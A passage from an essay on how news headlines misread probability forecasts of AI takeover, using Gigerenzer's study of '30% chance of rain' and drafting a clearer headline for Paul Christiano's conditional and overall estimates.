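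A reader who saw only "high risk" could reasonably have imagined anything from 10% to 90%. The climate studies can't narrow that range, because nobody tested that phrase or an event like a takeover.

### What is a 10% risk a percentage of?

Percentages are less vague than adjectives, but readers may still misunderstand what they refer to. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this answer, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan did. The most common answer in those four cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Others thought it would rain in 30% of the region, and a few thought three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

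People who take a 30% chance of rain to mean rain for 30% of the day, or over 30% of the region, turn a possibility into a certainty. Some people similarly took Christiano's three years as a countdown. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists in Italy dislike uncertainty and reduce percentages to "it will rain or it will not rain". The Danish headline saying that AI will kill us in three years likewise presented a possible takeover as certain.

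The most likely misreading of "a 10% risk of AI takeover" is probably that one expert in ten expects a takeover, because news stories about AI risk cite surveys of researchers. Constantin guarded against this in her headline for The Next Web by naming one board member as the source.

Gigerenzer and colleagues advise forecasters to say what class of events a probability refers to. This is easy for rain, because there have been thousands of similar days. There has never been an AI takeover, and there is no set of similar years to count. The best substitute is the set of Christiano's own forecasts. If his judgement is good, about one in ten of the events to which he gives a 10% chance should happen. His figure is useful to readers as a measure of his confidence.

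Misreading a forecast may not matter much in practice. People who understood the rain forecast correctly would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 51% for those who thought the percentage referred to part of the region. Similarly, readers who misunderstood "10%" may have ended up about as worried as those who understood it. Mistakes about time periods and conditions were probably more harmful, because they changed how large the risk seemed.

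### Should researchers publish such probabilities?

An editorial in Nature described "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk as unconstructive and called for discussion of present harms instead. The title of an essay responding to it, *Big bang, low bar*, suggests the reply that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be to deserve serious attention. Applying that rule requires at least a rough idea of the probability, so the rule is also an argument for publishing numbers.

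Numbers also let people hold a forecaster to account, but only to a limited extent. Suppose someone is equally inclined to believe a forecaster who puts the risk of a takeover this year at 10% and another who puts it at 1%. If the year passes without a takeover, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only 0.99 to 0.90, so that person should now favour the second forecaster by about 52 to 48. It would take many years without a takeover to show clearly which forecaster was more accurate. If a takeover did happen, few people would be able to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

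The coin flip would be a sharper test, since three years without a takeover would count against it by about two to one compared with a 1% forecast. But that result would count only if developers had gone as fast as they could. If they slow down, the forecast doesn't apply, and readers who never saw that condition may wrongly conclude in November 2029 that Christiano was mistaken.

The main argument against publishing a percentage is that it looks more exact than the judgement behind it. A figure of 10% looks the same whether it comes from a weather service's computer or one person's intuition. Numbers are also easy to copy without the words that explain them, as happened to Christiano's rough 10%.

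These are real drawbacks, but using only adjectives would have had drawbacks too. Christiano gave no number in his remark about AI accidents, and Wells still turned it into a claim that AI will probably kill most of us. Gibbs quoted Christiano's phrase "meaningful risk" in Newsweek without the footnote that put numbers on it, so her readers could not tell whether he meant 4% or 40%. A rough number, with the period it covered, would have been more informative. The stronger lesson of the dispute is that "roughly one in ten, and this is my own judgement" is harder to mistake for a measurement than "10%".

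### A headline that keeps the essentials

A headline has room for very little, but the event, the number, the period, the condition and the speaker can all fit. Constantin's nearly does this already, and it needs no condition because Christiano's 10% is an overall estimate. The coin flip is more difficult. Futurism's headline for it had 14 words:

> OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year

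A version with 16 words could be:

> OpenAI board member: 50-50 risk of AI takeover within three years if labs go all out

"50-50" is about as rough as the "coin flip" Christiano mentioned. "Within" avoids the mistake in B.T.'s headline. Ending with "if labs race" would be shorter, but people often say AI companies are already racing, so many readers would assume the condition had been met.

The first sentence could then be:

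OpenAI Foundation board member Paul Christiano said in Toronto last week that AI systems have about a 50% chance of taking control from humanity within three years if developers build them as fast as they can.

That is 35 words, which is an ordinary length for a news story. It still allows one mistake, because a reader may take the 50% for Christiano's overall forecast. The second sentence should prevent that:

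> He does not expect companies to go that fast, and in September he put the overall risk of losing control of AI within three years at 15%.

Wilkins had access to all the information in these sentences, since Gizmodo had published both estimates four days earlier. Patel did something similar in his podcast summary, where he used four words, "absent any slowing down", to state the condition on the one-in-three chance of superintelligence.

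Nobody has tested whether readers would understand the new headline better. In a simple experiment, researchers could show one group Futurism's headline and another group the new one, then ask both what Christiano thinks will happen, by when, and how likely he thinks it is. They could also ask whether readers would click on the headline, since an editor would want to know that first.
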